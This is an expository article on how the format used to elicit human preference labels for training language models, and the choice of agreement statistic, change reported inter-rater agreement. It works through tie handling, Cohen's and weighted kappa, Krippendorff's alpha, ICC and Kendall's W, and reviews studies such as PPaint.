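# How elicitation format shapes measured preference agreement

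## What preference labels record and why raters disagree

A preference label records one person's judgement of an AI system's answers. That person, called a rater, might judge that one answer is better than another, or give an answer five points out of seven. The elicitation format is the question the rater is asked and the responses allowed. Developers of language models, the systems behind chat assistants, collect large numbers of preference labels, usually from paid workers, and use them to train and compare models.

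Training needs labels because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used labels to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and had them rank several answers to the same prompt. It then trained a reward model on those rankings. This second network takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much the contractors would like the answer. OpenAI then adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher numbers. It also used labels to test the result, and raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size without the extra training, 85% of the time.

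The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives answers A and B the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ and sets

$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

so that equal rewards predict an even split and a lead of one point predicts that about 73% of choices go to A. Training moves the rewards until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible. Scores need no such bridge. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescaled scores from 1 to 7 onto a range from 0 to 1 and trained a reward model to reproduce them with the smallest squared error.

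Giving each answer a single score, regardless of who reads it, treats different people's judgements as noisy estimates of one true preference, an assumption that *Judging with Confidence* (2025) makes explicit. Under that assumption, agreement between raters is an obvious check on the labels, since a reward model can learn little from a label that no second rater would reproduce. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers kept only the raters who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and they used agreement rates between raters as "crude measures of quality". Papers that present a new set of labels have reported such rates ever since.

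### One prompt in six formats

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of raters disagreeing over answer length. The prompt, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers. One answer gives a numbered list of factors in 356 words. The other, at 53 words, mainly says that the choice depends on personal taste.

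Suppose a rater finds B a little better. Ranking needs more than two answers, so this example includes an invented answer C that only recommends silver. The responses below are also invented, but one person could give all of them.

| Elicitation format | Question | Response | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which answer is better, A or B? | B | B beats A |
| Separate ratings | How good is this answer, from 1 to 7? (each answer shown alone) | 5 for A, 5 for B | Two scores, which imply a tie |
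| Choice with a tie option | Is A better, is B better, or are they about the same? | About the same | A tie |
| Strength-of-preference scale | Is A or B better, and is it slightly or much better? | B, slightly | B beats A by a small margin |
| Ranking | Put A, B and C in order. | B, A, C | B beats A, B beats C, A beats C |
| Critique-then-rate | What is wrong with each answer? Now score it from 1 to 7. | "A is too long. B doesn't help me choose." 5 for A, 4 for B | Two comments and two scores, which imply that A beats B |

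B wins in three rows, two rows show a tie, and A wins in the last.

Projects often mix the formats. MultiPref's raters could call a tie or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better. The 2020 summarization project had raters use a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Before seeing the original post, they also wrote down what they took each summary to mean. HelpSteer2, another dataset that Zhang and colleagues examine, contains only separate ratings from 1 to 5, so any preference between two answers has to be calculated by subtracting one score from the other.

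### From felt value to label

A simple model explains how one person can produce all six rows. Suppose that a rater who reads an answer forms some impression of how good it is, its felt value, and that this impression has three parts:

felt value = shared quality + stable personal difference + momentary noise

Shared quality is what raters in general see in the answer. The stable personal difference is what a particular rater adds or takes away every time, perhaps because she dislikes lists. Momentary noise is everything that would not recur if she judged the answer again, such as a skipped line, tiredness, or a stray association.

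A rater's felt values can't be observed, and the labels she gives depend on the format and its thresholds. Suppose her felt values are 5.1 for answer A, 5.4 for B and 4.0 for C. In a forced choice between A and B, she picks B because its value is 0.3 higher. On a seven-point scale, she rounds to the nearest whole number, so A and B both get a 5 and look tied, even though she never called them tied. If the format offers a tie, she chooses it whenever the difference is below 0.5, so she calls A and B tied. On a strength scale with no tie option, she says "much better" only when the gap exceeds one point, so she rates B "slightly better" than A. In a ranking, she puts B first, A second and C third.

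In this example, critique-then-rate changed the rater's judgement. Writing the comment made her notice that B does not help the user choose, and her felt value for B fell to 4.3. In the other five rows, her judgement stayed the same and only the way it was recorded varied. A comparison of formats that does not separate these two effects can easily mistake the effect of a rounding rule for a change in judgement.

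Tie thresholds also differ between people, so two raters with identical preferences can give different labels. A second rater with the same felt values as the first but a tie threshold of 0.2 answers "B" where the first answers "about the same". Raters with opposite preferences can also give the same label. If one rater prefers B by 0.3 and another prefers A by 0.3, a forced choice produces a strict reversal, in which the two labels name opposite winners. With a tie option and a threshold of 0.5 for both, they both answer "about the same".

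The idea comes from psychological testing, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest recent statement of it for data labelling. Its model includes a shared value for each item, a stable deviation for each person on each item, and situational noise, plus separate terms for how hard the item is for everybody and for each person's general habits. A link function then turns the hidden quantity into a label. The three-part model instead represents a hard item as a small gap or large noise, and includes a rater's habits with the scale in the thresholds.

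Chew and colleagues tried a version of their model on 500 items that four annotators had labelled and then reviewed two months later. Items, annotators and rounds all contributed to departures from the consensus label, with standard deviations of 0.74, 0.30 and 0.22 on the log-odds scale. But the annotators were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which leaves much less room for taste than the necklace question. These standard deviations would probably be different for preferences, where personal differences are likely to matter more.

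### Three kinds of consistency

"Agreement" can mean several things, and the model shows why they come apart.

Between-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same label. Stable personal differences, noise in each judgement, and differences in raters' thresholds can all lower it. Almost all published agreement rates measure between-rater agreement.

Within-rater consistency is how often one rater gives the same label when asked the same question again in the same format. The rater's tastes are the same both times, and their thresholds are roughly the same, so momentary noise is the most likely reason for a changed label. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of answers to their own past questions. They preferred the same answer as before in only 68.0% of the comparisons, though the sample is very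 small.

Cross-format consistency is how often the preference implied by one format matches the one given in another. Noise, differing thresholds and any effect of the format on the judgement itself can all lower it. Bansal and colleagues found that separate ratings and direct choices gave the same result (A, B or equal) in only 40.6% of 500 human comparisons. They collected the two kinds of label independently from a pool of raters, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between raters.

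### What low agreement leaves open

Suppose 100 raters each make one forced choice between A and B, and the vote is 50 to 50. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that several explanations fit these votes equally well. The raters may have no settled view and answer at random each time. Half may consistently prefer A and the other half B. Or all 100 may think the answers are equal and pick at random because they have to choose one. Collecting more votes of the same kind does not distinguish these cases. Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same rater repeatedly reveals a lasting split, and that offering a tie option reveals hidden ties. Their evidence is mathematical, with simulated data only, but no experiment is needed to establish that single forced choices cannot separate the three cases.

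Disagreement caused by noise calls for collecting more labels and averaging them. But averaging would erase a lasting difference between raters, which may call for a system that answers different people differently.

Lasting disagreement between raters does not necessarily reflect genuine pluralism, which means stable personal differences that come from what people value or need. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will be consistent and they will keep disagreeing, but the instructions may be at fault. Chew and colleagues count reliably missing sarcasm as stable error, because the rater would reject her own label on review. Repeated labeling can therefore rule out noise, but it cannot by itself establish a difference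 in values.

At the opposite extreme, Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a rater in PRISM, a dataset with ratings on a 100-point scale, who scored the same exchange at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The exchange was a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, so the rater presumably had no preference to measure. The case is one of 44 that Ghafouri and colleagues selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

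Zhang and colleagues make the best-known case that individual tastes, not annotator mistakes, drive most disagreements between raters. They found diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which raters gave only ties or slight preferences. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an underspecified prompt in about a fifth. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

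That is plausible, but the method can't fully establish it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and nobody asked the raters to judge again. A difference in length can make a single rater waver as well as give two raters a reason to disagree. In the reading data from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), going back and forth between the two answers is associated with higher rates of disagreement, which looks more like indecision than conviction. But *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces experts' disagreement about the safety of mental-health answers to their differing frameworks and norms, and more careful reading would not remove that disagreement. A single agreement rate mixes the two kinds.

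### What high agreement leaves open

Published rates of agreement between raters mostly fall between 60% and 80%. In the 2020 summarization project, raters agreed on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% among the raters who supplied training labels and 77.3% among a separate group who supplied none. Bansal and colleagues (2023) got 62.7% when they compared one rater with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students judge 300 pairs of Chinese answers with a tie option, and any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs.

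The tie option has the highest agreement in this list, but the format may not be the reason. The raters, the answers, the language and the counting rules also differ, and any of these can change the figure. In the 2020 project, agreement varied even though the format stayed the same. Its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed together.

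Selecting raters or samples can also raise measured agreement. InstructGPT's figure of 72.6% came after a screening that favoured raters who agreed with the researchers, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, so agreement computed on the remaining samples is higher than it was across the full set.

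Jin and colleagues' data contain a starker case. They gave the same pairs to six model judges, language models that label pairs in place of people, and found that any two models agreed on roughly 90% to 96% of pairs. The same models agreed with one of the three students on only 74% to 80%. Ranking labels by agreement alone would put the models' labels first in the study, despite that student's frequent disagreement with them. Judges who share a habit agree with each other whether or not the habit is good, so the point does not depend on the skill of these models, which are older ones, including GPT-4.

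Formats can also produce agreement that doesn't reflect shared preferences. With two options, raters who answer at random match half the time, which is one reason researchers also use coefficients that correct for chance. A broad tie option lets raters with opposite leanings give the same label, as in the example of the two raters 0.3 apart. A forced choice between answers that nobody can tell apart in quality may push everyone towards whatever is easiest to see, such as the longer text. Their labels would then match closely because they record the length of the answers.

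## How response options and agreement statistics change the reported figure

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers, and each may pick A, pick B or call a tie. Both pick A on 30 pairs, both pick B on 30, and both call a tie on 10. On 20 pairs exactly one of them calls a tie, and on the last 10 they pick opposite winners. If the mismatches fall evenly in every direction, the counts are:

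| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: tie | Rater 2: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Rater 1: tie | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Rater 1: B | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Researchers could truthfully report that these two raters agree on 70%, 75%, 86% or 90% of pairs, even if neither rater's opinion of any answer changed. This 20-point spread is as wide as the range that covers most published agreement rates.

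### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with matching labels}}{\text{all items}}$$

In the example, exact agreement is (30 + 10 + 30)/100, or 70%. It suits formats with only a few labels, such as a forced choice or a choice with a tie option. On a 100-point scale it is close to useless, because scores of 71 and 72 count as a disagreement.

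Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that would happen by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items that rater 1 and rater 2 label $k$, so $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters chose labels independently at these rates. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is below chance.

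Each rater in the example picks A 40% of the time, B 40% and a tie 20%. By chance, they would both pick A on 16% of pairs, both pick B on 16% and both call a tie on 4%, so they would agree on 36% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 0.53.

Kappa suits two raters who choose among a few labels. For more than two raters, Fleiss's kappa averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each item and estimates chance agreement from all raters' pooled labels.

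Chance-corrected agreement depends on how the analyst chooses to model chance. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give an example in which two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information, and agree on 70. The corrected figure is 0.40 if chance means that both labels are equally likely. It is 0.341 with Scott's pi, which estimates chance from the two people's pooled labels, and 0.348 with kappa, which uses how often each person chose each label.

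These two people have the same raw agreement as the preference raters above, but their kappa is 0.35 rather than 0.53. They chose between only two labels, so they would have matched by chance on 54% of items, compared with 36% for the preference raters.

### Five ways to treat the same ties

Now suppose the raters have the same preferences but no tie option, so they settle each felt tie by tossing a coin. The 60 pairs on which both raters picked the same winner still match. On the 10 pairs that both raters felt were tied, their coin tosses agree half the time, which adds 5 matches. On the 20 pairs that only one rater felt were tied, the coin toss matches the other rater's pick half the time, which adds 10.

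Raw agreement rises to 75%. But both raters now pick A and B equally often, so chance agreement rises to 50% and kappa falls to (0.75 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.50. Forced choice therefore appears to increase agreement when measured by raw agreement, but to reduce it when measured by kappa.

Breaking ties by coin flip assumes that the raters share no tendency in how they would choose. If both raters instead picked the longer answer in the 10 pairs they both called ties, they would agree on all 10, and raw agreement would reach 80% even with the single ties still decided by coin flip.

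Researchers can also keep the tie option and then drop every pair that either rater marked as a tie. That leaves 70 pairs with 60 matches, so raw agreement is 86% and kappa is 0.71. Agreement is higher partly because the remaining pairs, on which both raters saw a winner, are easier to judge. This method also discards 10 pairs that both raters marked as ties.

Another choice is to count a tie as compatible with either pick, which Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, call soft agreement. Strict agreement requires both raters to give the same label, with a tie as a separate label. Soft agreement also includes every pair on which either rater called a tie, so only opposite picks count as disagreement. In the example, soft agreement is 90%. However, raters who chose at random but used each label at the same rates would pick opposite winners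 on only 32% of pairs, so chance alone gives 68% soft agreement. The figure corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.69.

Weighted kappa lies between strict and soft counting. It gives each combination of labels $i$ and $j$ a penalty $w_{ij}$ that grows with the distance between them:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{1i}\,p_{2j}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of items that rater 1 labels $i$ and rater 2 labels $j$. With linear weights the penalty is the number of steps between the labels, and with quadratic weights it is that number squared. Weighted kappa suits two raters whose responses have an order, as on a rating scale or a strength-of-preference scale.

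Weighted kappa can place a tie between A and B, so that a tie is one step from either pick and opposite picks are two steps apart. With quadratic weights, each of the 20 single ties has a penalty of 1 and each of the 10 reversals has a penalty of 4, an average of 0.6 per pair. By chance, 32% of pairs would be one step apart and 32% two steps apart, for an average penalty of 1.6. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.6/1.6 = 0.625, which rounds to 0.63. Linear weights give 0.58. They are equivalent to giving a single tie half credit, the rule Bansal and colleagues used.

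| Treatment of ties | Agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third label (strict agreement) | 70% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Forced choice, with felt ties settled by coin | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Half credit for a single tie (linear weights) | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |
| Three-quarters credit for a single tie (quadratic weights) | 85% | 60% | 0.63 |
| Every pair with a tie dropped | 86% | 50% | 0.71 |
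| A tie is compatible with either pick (soft agreement) | 90% | 68% | 0.69 |

The measured disagreement depends on whether raters may call a tie, even when only strict reversals are counted. The raters prefer opposite items on 10% of pairs when ties are allowed and on 25% when they are not.

Real data show the same instability. Dsouza and Kovatchev had students both compare pairs of answers and score the answers singly. Strict agreement was higher for comparisons (59%) than for scores (54%), but soft agreement was higher for scores (86%) than for comparisons (81%). The order reversed because soft agreement also counts pairs on which exactly one of the two raters had a tie. These were 32% of pairs when the preferences came from scores and 22% when the raters compared the answers directly, so which format produces more agreement depends on how ties are treated. Weighted kappa was nearly equal,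 at 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for scores.

### Fewer labels and lopsided labels

Adding a third equally likely label lowers chance agreement from a half to a third. Merging labels raises chance agreement and can never lower raw agreement. Researchers merge labels whenever they reduce a strength scale to a plain choice, or a seven-point rating to "good" and "bad".

The effect on kappa is harder to guess. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) proves that in any nontrivial table with three or more labels, some merger raises kappa and some other merger lowers it. In one example, from Cohen's original 1960 paper, 200 pairs of parents each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa was 0.49. Merging the first two descriptions lowers it to 0.31, while merging the last two raises it to 0.56.

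The 100 preference pairs show the same pattern. Merging "tie" with "B" changes the question to whether A is better or not, and gives 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.58. Merging "A" with "B" changes the question to whether there is a winner, and again gives 80% raw agreement, but a kappa of only 0.38. By kappa, these raters agree less about whether there is a winner than about which answer wins, and a single figure for the three-label table doesn't show this difference.

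A separate problem arises when one label is much more common than the rest. Chance agreement is then high, which leaves little room for observed agreement to exceed it. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, drew attention to this effect in language research. In an example that Artstein and Poesio borrow from them, 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

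The way researchers record preference labels can change how lopsided the data look, and therefore kappa. Suppose a strong model X and a weaker model Y answer 100 prompts. Two raters both prefer X on 85 pairs and both prefer Y on 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater preferring X on 5 of them, so they agree on 90% of pairs. If the researchers record the winner by model name, each rater chooses X 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, and kappa is 0.44. If they record the winner by its side of the screen, and X appeared equally often on the left and the right, each rater chooses "left" half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.80.

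Both calculations are correct. The lower figure measures whether the raters can pick out the unusual prompts on which Y did better, while the higher one measures whether they agree on the winner, compared with people who pick a side at random. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) suggests Gwet's AC1 as a more stable coefficient when one label is much more common than the other. For two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the pooled share of one label. Here AC1 is 0.88 even when the researchers record winners by model name.

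### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa needs every rater to label every item, or at least a fixed number of labels per item. Preference projects often have neither, since each worker sees only part of the data. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and any pattern of gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

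$D_o$ is the average difference between labels that different raters gave to the same item. $D_e$ is the average difference between any two labels drawn from the whole pool, whoever gave them and to whatever item. For labels without an order, the difference is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't. For scores with equal steps (interval data), it is $(c-k)^2$. For ordered labels, it depends on how many responses lie between the two:

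$$\delta^2_{ck} = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

where $n_g$ is the number of times anyone used label $g$. Two points that sit far apart on paper count as close if raters hardly ever use the points between them.

On the 100 pairs, alpha is 0.534 if a tie is treated as a separate, unordered label and 0.627 if it is treated as lying between A and B. In Krippendorff's example, with four observers, twelve items and some labels missing, alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered, 0.815 if ordered and 0.849 if equally spaced. Reporting "Krippendorff's alpha" is therefore incomplete without the difference function, which defines how far apart any two labels are.

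Alpha and Cohen's kappa are different statistics, although James calls them equivalent for two raters and unordered labels. Alpha estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels, as Scott's pi does, while kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies. On the 100 pairs, alpha is 0.534 and kappa is 0.531, but the gap widens when the raters use the labels at different rates.

Partial credit can hide reversals on strength-of-preference scales. On a four-point scale with no tie, "A slightly better" is next to both "A much better" and "B slightly better". A coefficient that weights disagreements only by distance gives both pairs the same small penalty, although only the second pair disagrees about whether A or B is better. Researchers who care about the winner should report agreement on it separately.

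### Raters who score at different levels

For separate ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It rests on a simple account of a score: an overall average, plus the quality of the item, plus the rater's general level (she scores high or low across the board), plus everything left over. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out two versions:

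$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{level}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance, which measures how much that part of the score varies. The consistency version ignores differences in how high or low raters score overall, while the absolute version counts them as disagreement. A clear gap between the two versions is evidence that raters differ in this way, and Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both in that case. Both versions include a rater's lasting dislike of long answers in "rest", along with her lapses of attention.

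Agreement statistics can differ widely on the same scores. Suppose one rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. Pearson correlation and the consistency ICC are both 1, because the raters put the answers in the same order with the same gaps. But the second rater scores every answer two points higher, so the absolute ICC is 0.33, alpha with equal steps is exactly 0, and percent agreement is 0%.

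Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found a severe real case in their own benchmark. Eight language models summed up the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's emojis for 290 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 6,960 scores with none missing. The correlation between any two raters was 0.17 or 0.18, which Sadab and Sakhawat at first reported as low but positive agreement.

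The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. When Sadab and Sakhawat switched to Krippendorff's alpha for ordered labels, they got 0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.039), which is no better than chance. One pair of raters had a correlation of 0.166 but an alpha of −0.109.

Pooling the scores can push alpha below zero here. Two scores drawn at random from the pool often come from the same rater, so they tend to be close together. The scores compared on each item always come from different raters, and one rater may score 1.5 points higher than the other.

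The absolute ICC on the same data was 0.116 for a single rater and a higher 0.282 for the average of all three, because averaging cancels some of the noise. A researcher could therefore report the agreement in these scores as 0.01, 0.12, 0.17 or 0.28.

Differences in scale use don't fully explain the disagreement in this study, because correlation is unaffected by differences in level and 0.17 is still very low. The raters also disagreed about which models were better. When Sadab and Sakhawat ranked the eight models by each rater's own averages, the rank correlations between raters were −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00. One rater's scores rose by about a third of a point with each extra emoji, while another's did not rise. This difference could reflect lasting tastes or different readings of the instructions. Three raters are too few to show how common such gaps are, and scoring emojis is quite different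 from judging a chat assistant's answers.

Whether a difference in level matters depends on how researchers will use the scores. If the same rater scores both answers and researchers subtract one score from the other, her level cancels out, so raters with identical preferences can still have an alpha near zero on their raw scores. If different raters score the two answers, the difference in their levels becomes part of the apparent preference. Even when the same rater scores both, one who averages 4.35 out of 5 has little room at the top of the scale and will give many pairs of answers the same score.

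Researchers sometimes mislabel the version of the ICC they use. In *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), a study of document search, three annotators rated results on a six-point scale. The paper describes its ICC of 0.84 as a measure of "absolute consistency", but the formula it prints is the consistency version, which ignores whether some annotators give higher ratings overall than others. The error probably matters little here, because alpha, which counts those differences, is 0.81.

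### Kendall's W for rankings

When raters put several answers in order, the usual summary is Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance. Let $m$ raters rank $n$ answers without ties, let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks that answer $i$ receives, and let $\bar R$ be the average of those sums. Then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Kendall's W is 1 if every rater gives the same order, and 0 if all the answers have the same rank sum. Suppose three raters rank four answers as 1, 2, 3, 4, then 1, 3, 2, 4, then 2, 1, 3, 4. The rank sums are 4, 6, 8 and 12, with an average of 7.5. The squared deviations from that average add up to 35, so W is 420/540, or 0.78.

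That figure is not comparable with a kappa of 0.78, because raters who rank at random produce an average W of $1/m$ rather than zero, which is 0.33 for three raters and 0.50 for two. The average rank correlation between raters, $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, is zero at chance, and in the example it is 0.67. W also measures only order, so a rater who finds the top two answers almost equal can give the same ranking as one who strongly prefers the first.

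### What a fair comparison of formats has to report

A paper helps readers most by reporting the full table of label combinations, because they can't recompute the other figures from an agreement rate alone. From the nine cells of the table for the 100 pairs, readers can recompute every figure this section derives from it, except the forced-choice figures, which also require an assumption about how raters settle ties.

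If a full table is impractical, readers need the rule for ties, the number of pairs it removed, and the raw agreement rate alongside a named chance-corrected coefficient. They also need the weights for weighted kappa and the difference function for alpha. According to *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, Koo and Li's guidelines for an ICC call for reporting the statistical model, whether the value refers to one rater or an average, whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and a confidence interval.

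Medical researchers have had such guidance for years but have not always followed it. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores relied on correlation, and that none of the studies that reported an ICC specified which version they used. Sadab and Sakhawat recommend also reporting each rater's mean and standard deviation, which would have immediately revealed the problem in their own data.

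Agreement figures are less certain than the usual two decimal places suggest. If two raters agree on 70% of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 61% to 79%, so a five-point difference between two formats could easily be due to chance. Adding pairs narrows the interval for those two raters but doesn't show how other raters would judge. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that with three raters, no number of sentences would give a reliable ranking of their eight models, whereas 27 raters would be enough with the 290 sentences they had.

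A comparison of the two formats should use the same raters and the same pairs for both, and convert both sets of responses to the same labels. The conversion affects what counts as agreement, so researchers should also check whether the same format scores higher on strict agreement, soft agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient. If the order changes, as it did for Dsouza and Kovatchev, the data don't support a claim that either format makes people agree more.

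## Comparing two answers against scoring each answer alone

Researchers often claim that raters agree more when they compare two answers than when they score each answer alone. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), a paper on combining both kinds of label, says that most published findings favor comparisons and lists only one paper that argues the opposite. It also describes ratings as the default way to collect feedback in most applications, so if the claim is right, much existing data is in the format that produces less agreement.

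Two experiments had the same raters both compare and score the same items. Comparing produced a clear gain among experts on Chinese painting, but almost none among students judging AI answers.

### How a comparison removes scale use

Scale use is a rater's habits with a rating scale, such as scoring high, low or only at the ends. Suppose two raters judge three answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Order, best first |
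|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | C, B, A |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | C, B, A |

They never give the same score, but if they had compared the answers, they would have picked the same winner all three times.

To see why, write the score that rater $r$ gives answer $i$ as

$$s_{ri} = a_r + b_r v_{ri}$$

where $v_{ri}$ is her felt value for the answer, $a_r$ is her general level and $b_r$ (always positive) is how widely she spreads her scores. The difference between her scores for two answers is $b_r(v_{rA} - v_{rB})$. Her level has dropped out, and her spread changes the size of the difference but never its sign. A forced choice depends only on the sign, so neither habit affects it.

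But the scores in the table imply the same three winners. If comparisons still show higher agreement after researchers convert each rater's scores into implied choices, the difference must have another cause.

A rater's scores can disagree with her direct comparisons for several reasons. Two answers that feel different to her can round to the same score, especially near the ends of the scale. Her standards can also drift, so that she scores the fiftieth answer more strictly than the first. And she may judge an answer differently when she can see the alternative.

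Scoring answers alone can produce higher agreement than comparing them, because some prompts receive two good answers and others two bad ones. Raters can easily agree that the bad answers are bad, which raises kappa or alpha on the scores. A comparison records only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, which may be much harder to agree on.

### PPaint: experts who rated and compared the same paintings

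*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes PPaint, a set of 150 Chinese paintings. The same raters judged each painting in both formats, whereas Bansal and colleagues kept only the items the same. The 15 raters, all specialists from fine-arts academies, worked in three panels of five. Each panel judged 50 paintings in one category: flowers and birds, landscapes, or figures.

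The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. To make the comparison fair to ratings, the researchers gave them reference paintings for the score levels, which they could look at again at any time while scoring. After a two-day rest, the experts compared paintings in pairs and, for each dimension, chose the better one or declared a tie. Each panel compared 612 of its 1,225 possible pairs.

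Comparisons did better on all four of the study's main measures, averaged over the 15 combinations of category and dimension:

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W between the five experts' rankings | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of a panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Sets of one high, one medium and one low painting put in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
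| Pairs that an expert's ranking orders as the panel's does | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Five experts ranking at random would have an average W of 0.20. The two W values correspond to average rank correlations between experts of about 0.74 and 0.62. Comparisons had the higher W in 14 of the 15 combinations. The third measure is the closest to a check on accuracy, because the experts had sorted the paintings into high, medium and low tiers through discussion.

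The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the ends of the scale (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this spread may come from the paintings rather than the experts' scoring habits, since each panel scored a different set. In the comparisons, experts called ties between 0% and 25.7% of the time, and those who called more ties agreed less with their panel. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, but experts who were less sure of their judgements would show the same pattern.

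Every expert also picked painting A more than half the time (52.8% to 70.0%). That could reflect how the researchers arranged the pairs. But if they assigned the sides at random, the experts shared a tendency to pick A, which would raise their raw agreement for reasons unrelated to the paintings.

Differences in the experts' average scores can't explain the gap in W, because converting each expert's scores to ranks removes those differences. An expert who averages 2.30 and one who averages 3.65 could still rank the paintings identically. But scores bunched at the ends of the scale can lower W. An expert who gives most paintings a 1 or a 5 leaves the paintings within each of those groups tied.

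### How much of the gain comes from pooling

An expert's ranking on one dimension rests on a single score per painting in the ratings, while each painting appears in about 24 pairs in the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues combined the pairwise choices with Elo, a chess rating method that transfers points from the loser to the winner, with a larger transfer after an unexpected win. A ranking built from about 24 judgements per painting would be steadier than one built from a single judgement, even if each comparison were as noisy as a score.

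The comparisons required more judgements and took about 108 expert-hours, while the ratings took about 7. In 108 hours the experts could have rated every painting roughly 15 times, and averaging those scores would also have reduced the noise, as long as the experts weren't repeating remembered answers.

Zhao and colleagues describe their controls as equalising the number of judgements and the number of experts, and conclude that the advantage is intrinsic to comparing. The first control doesn't fully equalise the number of judgements, because it turns each expert's scores into implied choices on the same 612 pairs. The comparison is still between 50 scores per dimension and 612 direct choices.

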